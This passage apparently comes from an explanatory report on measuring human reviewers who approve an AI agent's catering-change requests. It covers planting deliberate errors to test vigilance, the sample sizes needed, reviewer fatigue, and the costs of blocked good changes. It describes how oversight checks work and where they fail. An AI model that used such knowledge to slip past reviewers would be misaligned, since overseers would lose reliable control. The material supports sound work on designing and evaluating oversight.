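| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 19 to 21 hours |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 19 to 21 hours |

Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer like this one from Anthropic's testers, who would have caught about three. Fifty are enough to set the cutoff to within a few hours, and going from 100 to 400 changes almost nothing. To measure fatigue, the organiser would need about 100 planted errors early in people's shifts and another 100 late to reliably detect a fall from 17% to 5% in the share caught.

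Collecting results on even 50 planted errors may take a long time, because reviewers will start looking for them if they are common. If one request in 20 contains a planted error, 50 errors require 1,000 requests, and a conference that produces 40 requests would have to run 25 times. Most organisers will have to pool results from several reviewers or hold practice sessions with past requests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

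The planted errors should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors, 41% of the middle ones and 55% of the largest. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, so the organiser should count an error as caught only if the reviewer rejects the request. A request with a planted error must never reach the caterer, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic handled the same risk by changing only the text its testers saw.

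### Good changes that the rule blocks

The experts in *EduPanel* also objected to 10% of the ratings that were correct. If the organiser rejects correct catering changes at the same rate, and each lost change costs $300, these mistakes add about $29 to the average cost of a request, nearly three times the cost of the review. Asking would then save money only in the last 9.5 hours, even if somebody always answered.

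The log should therefore include every good change that the rule stopped, and whether the reviewer rejected it, answered too late or never answered. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, also calls for analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's output. The guidance covers significant decisions about people, and warns that the law may treat these as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system without a genuine assessment.

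Suppose that after ten conferences the log shows 400 requests, spread evenly over the last 24 hours, and 12 good changes lost. The reviews cost $4,000 and the lost changes $3,600. At a 2% error rate, about eight of the requests were mistakes, and each would have cost about $1,925 on average if the agent had acted alone. The reviewers have to stop at least four of the eight for the cutoff to pay for itself.
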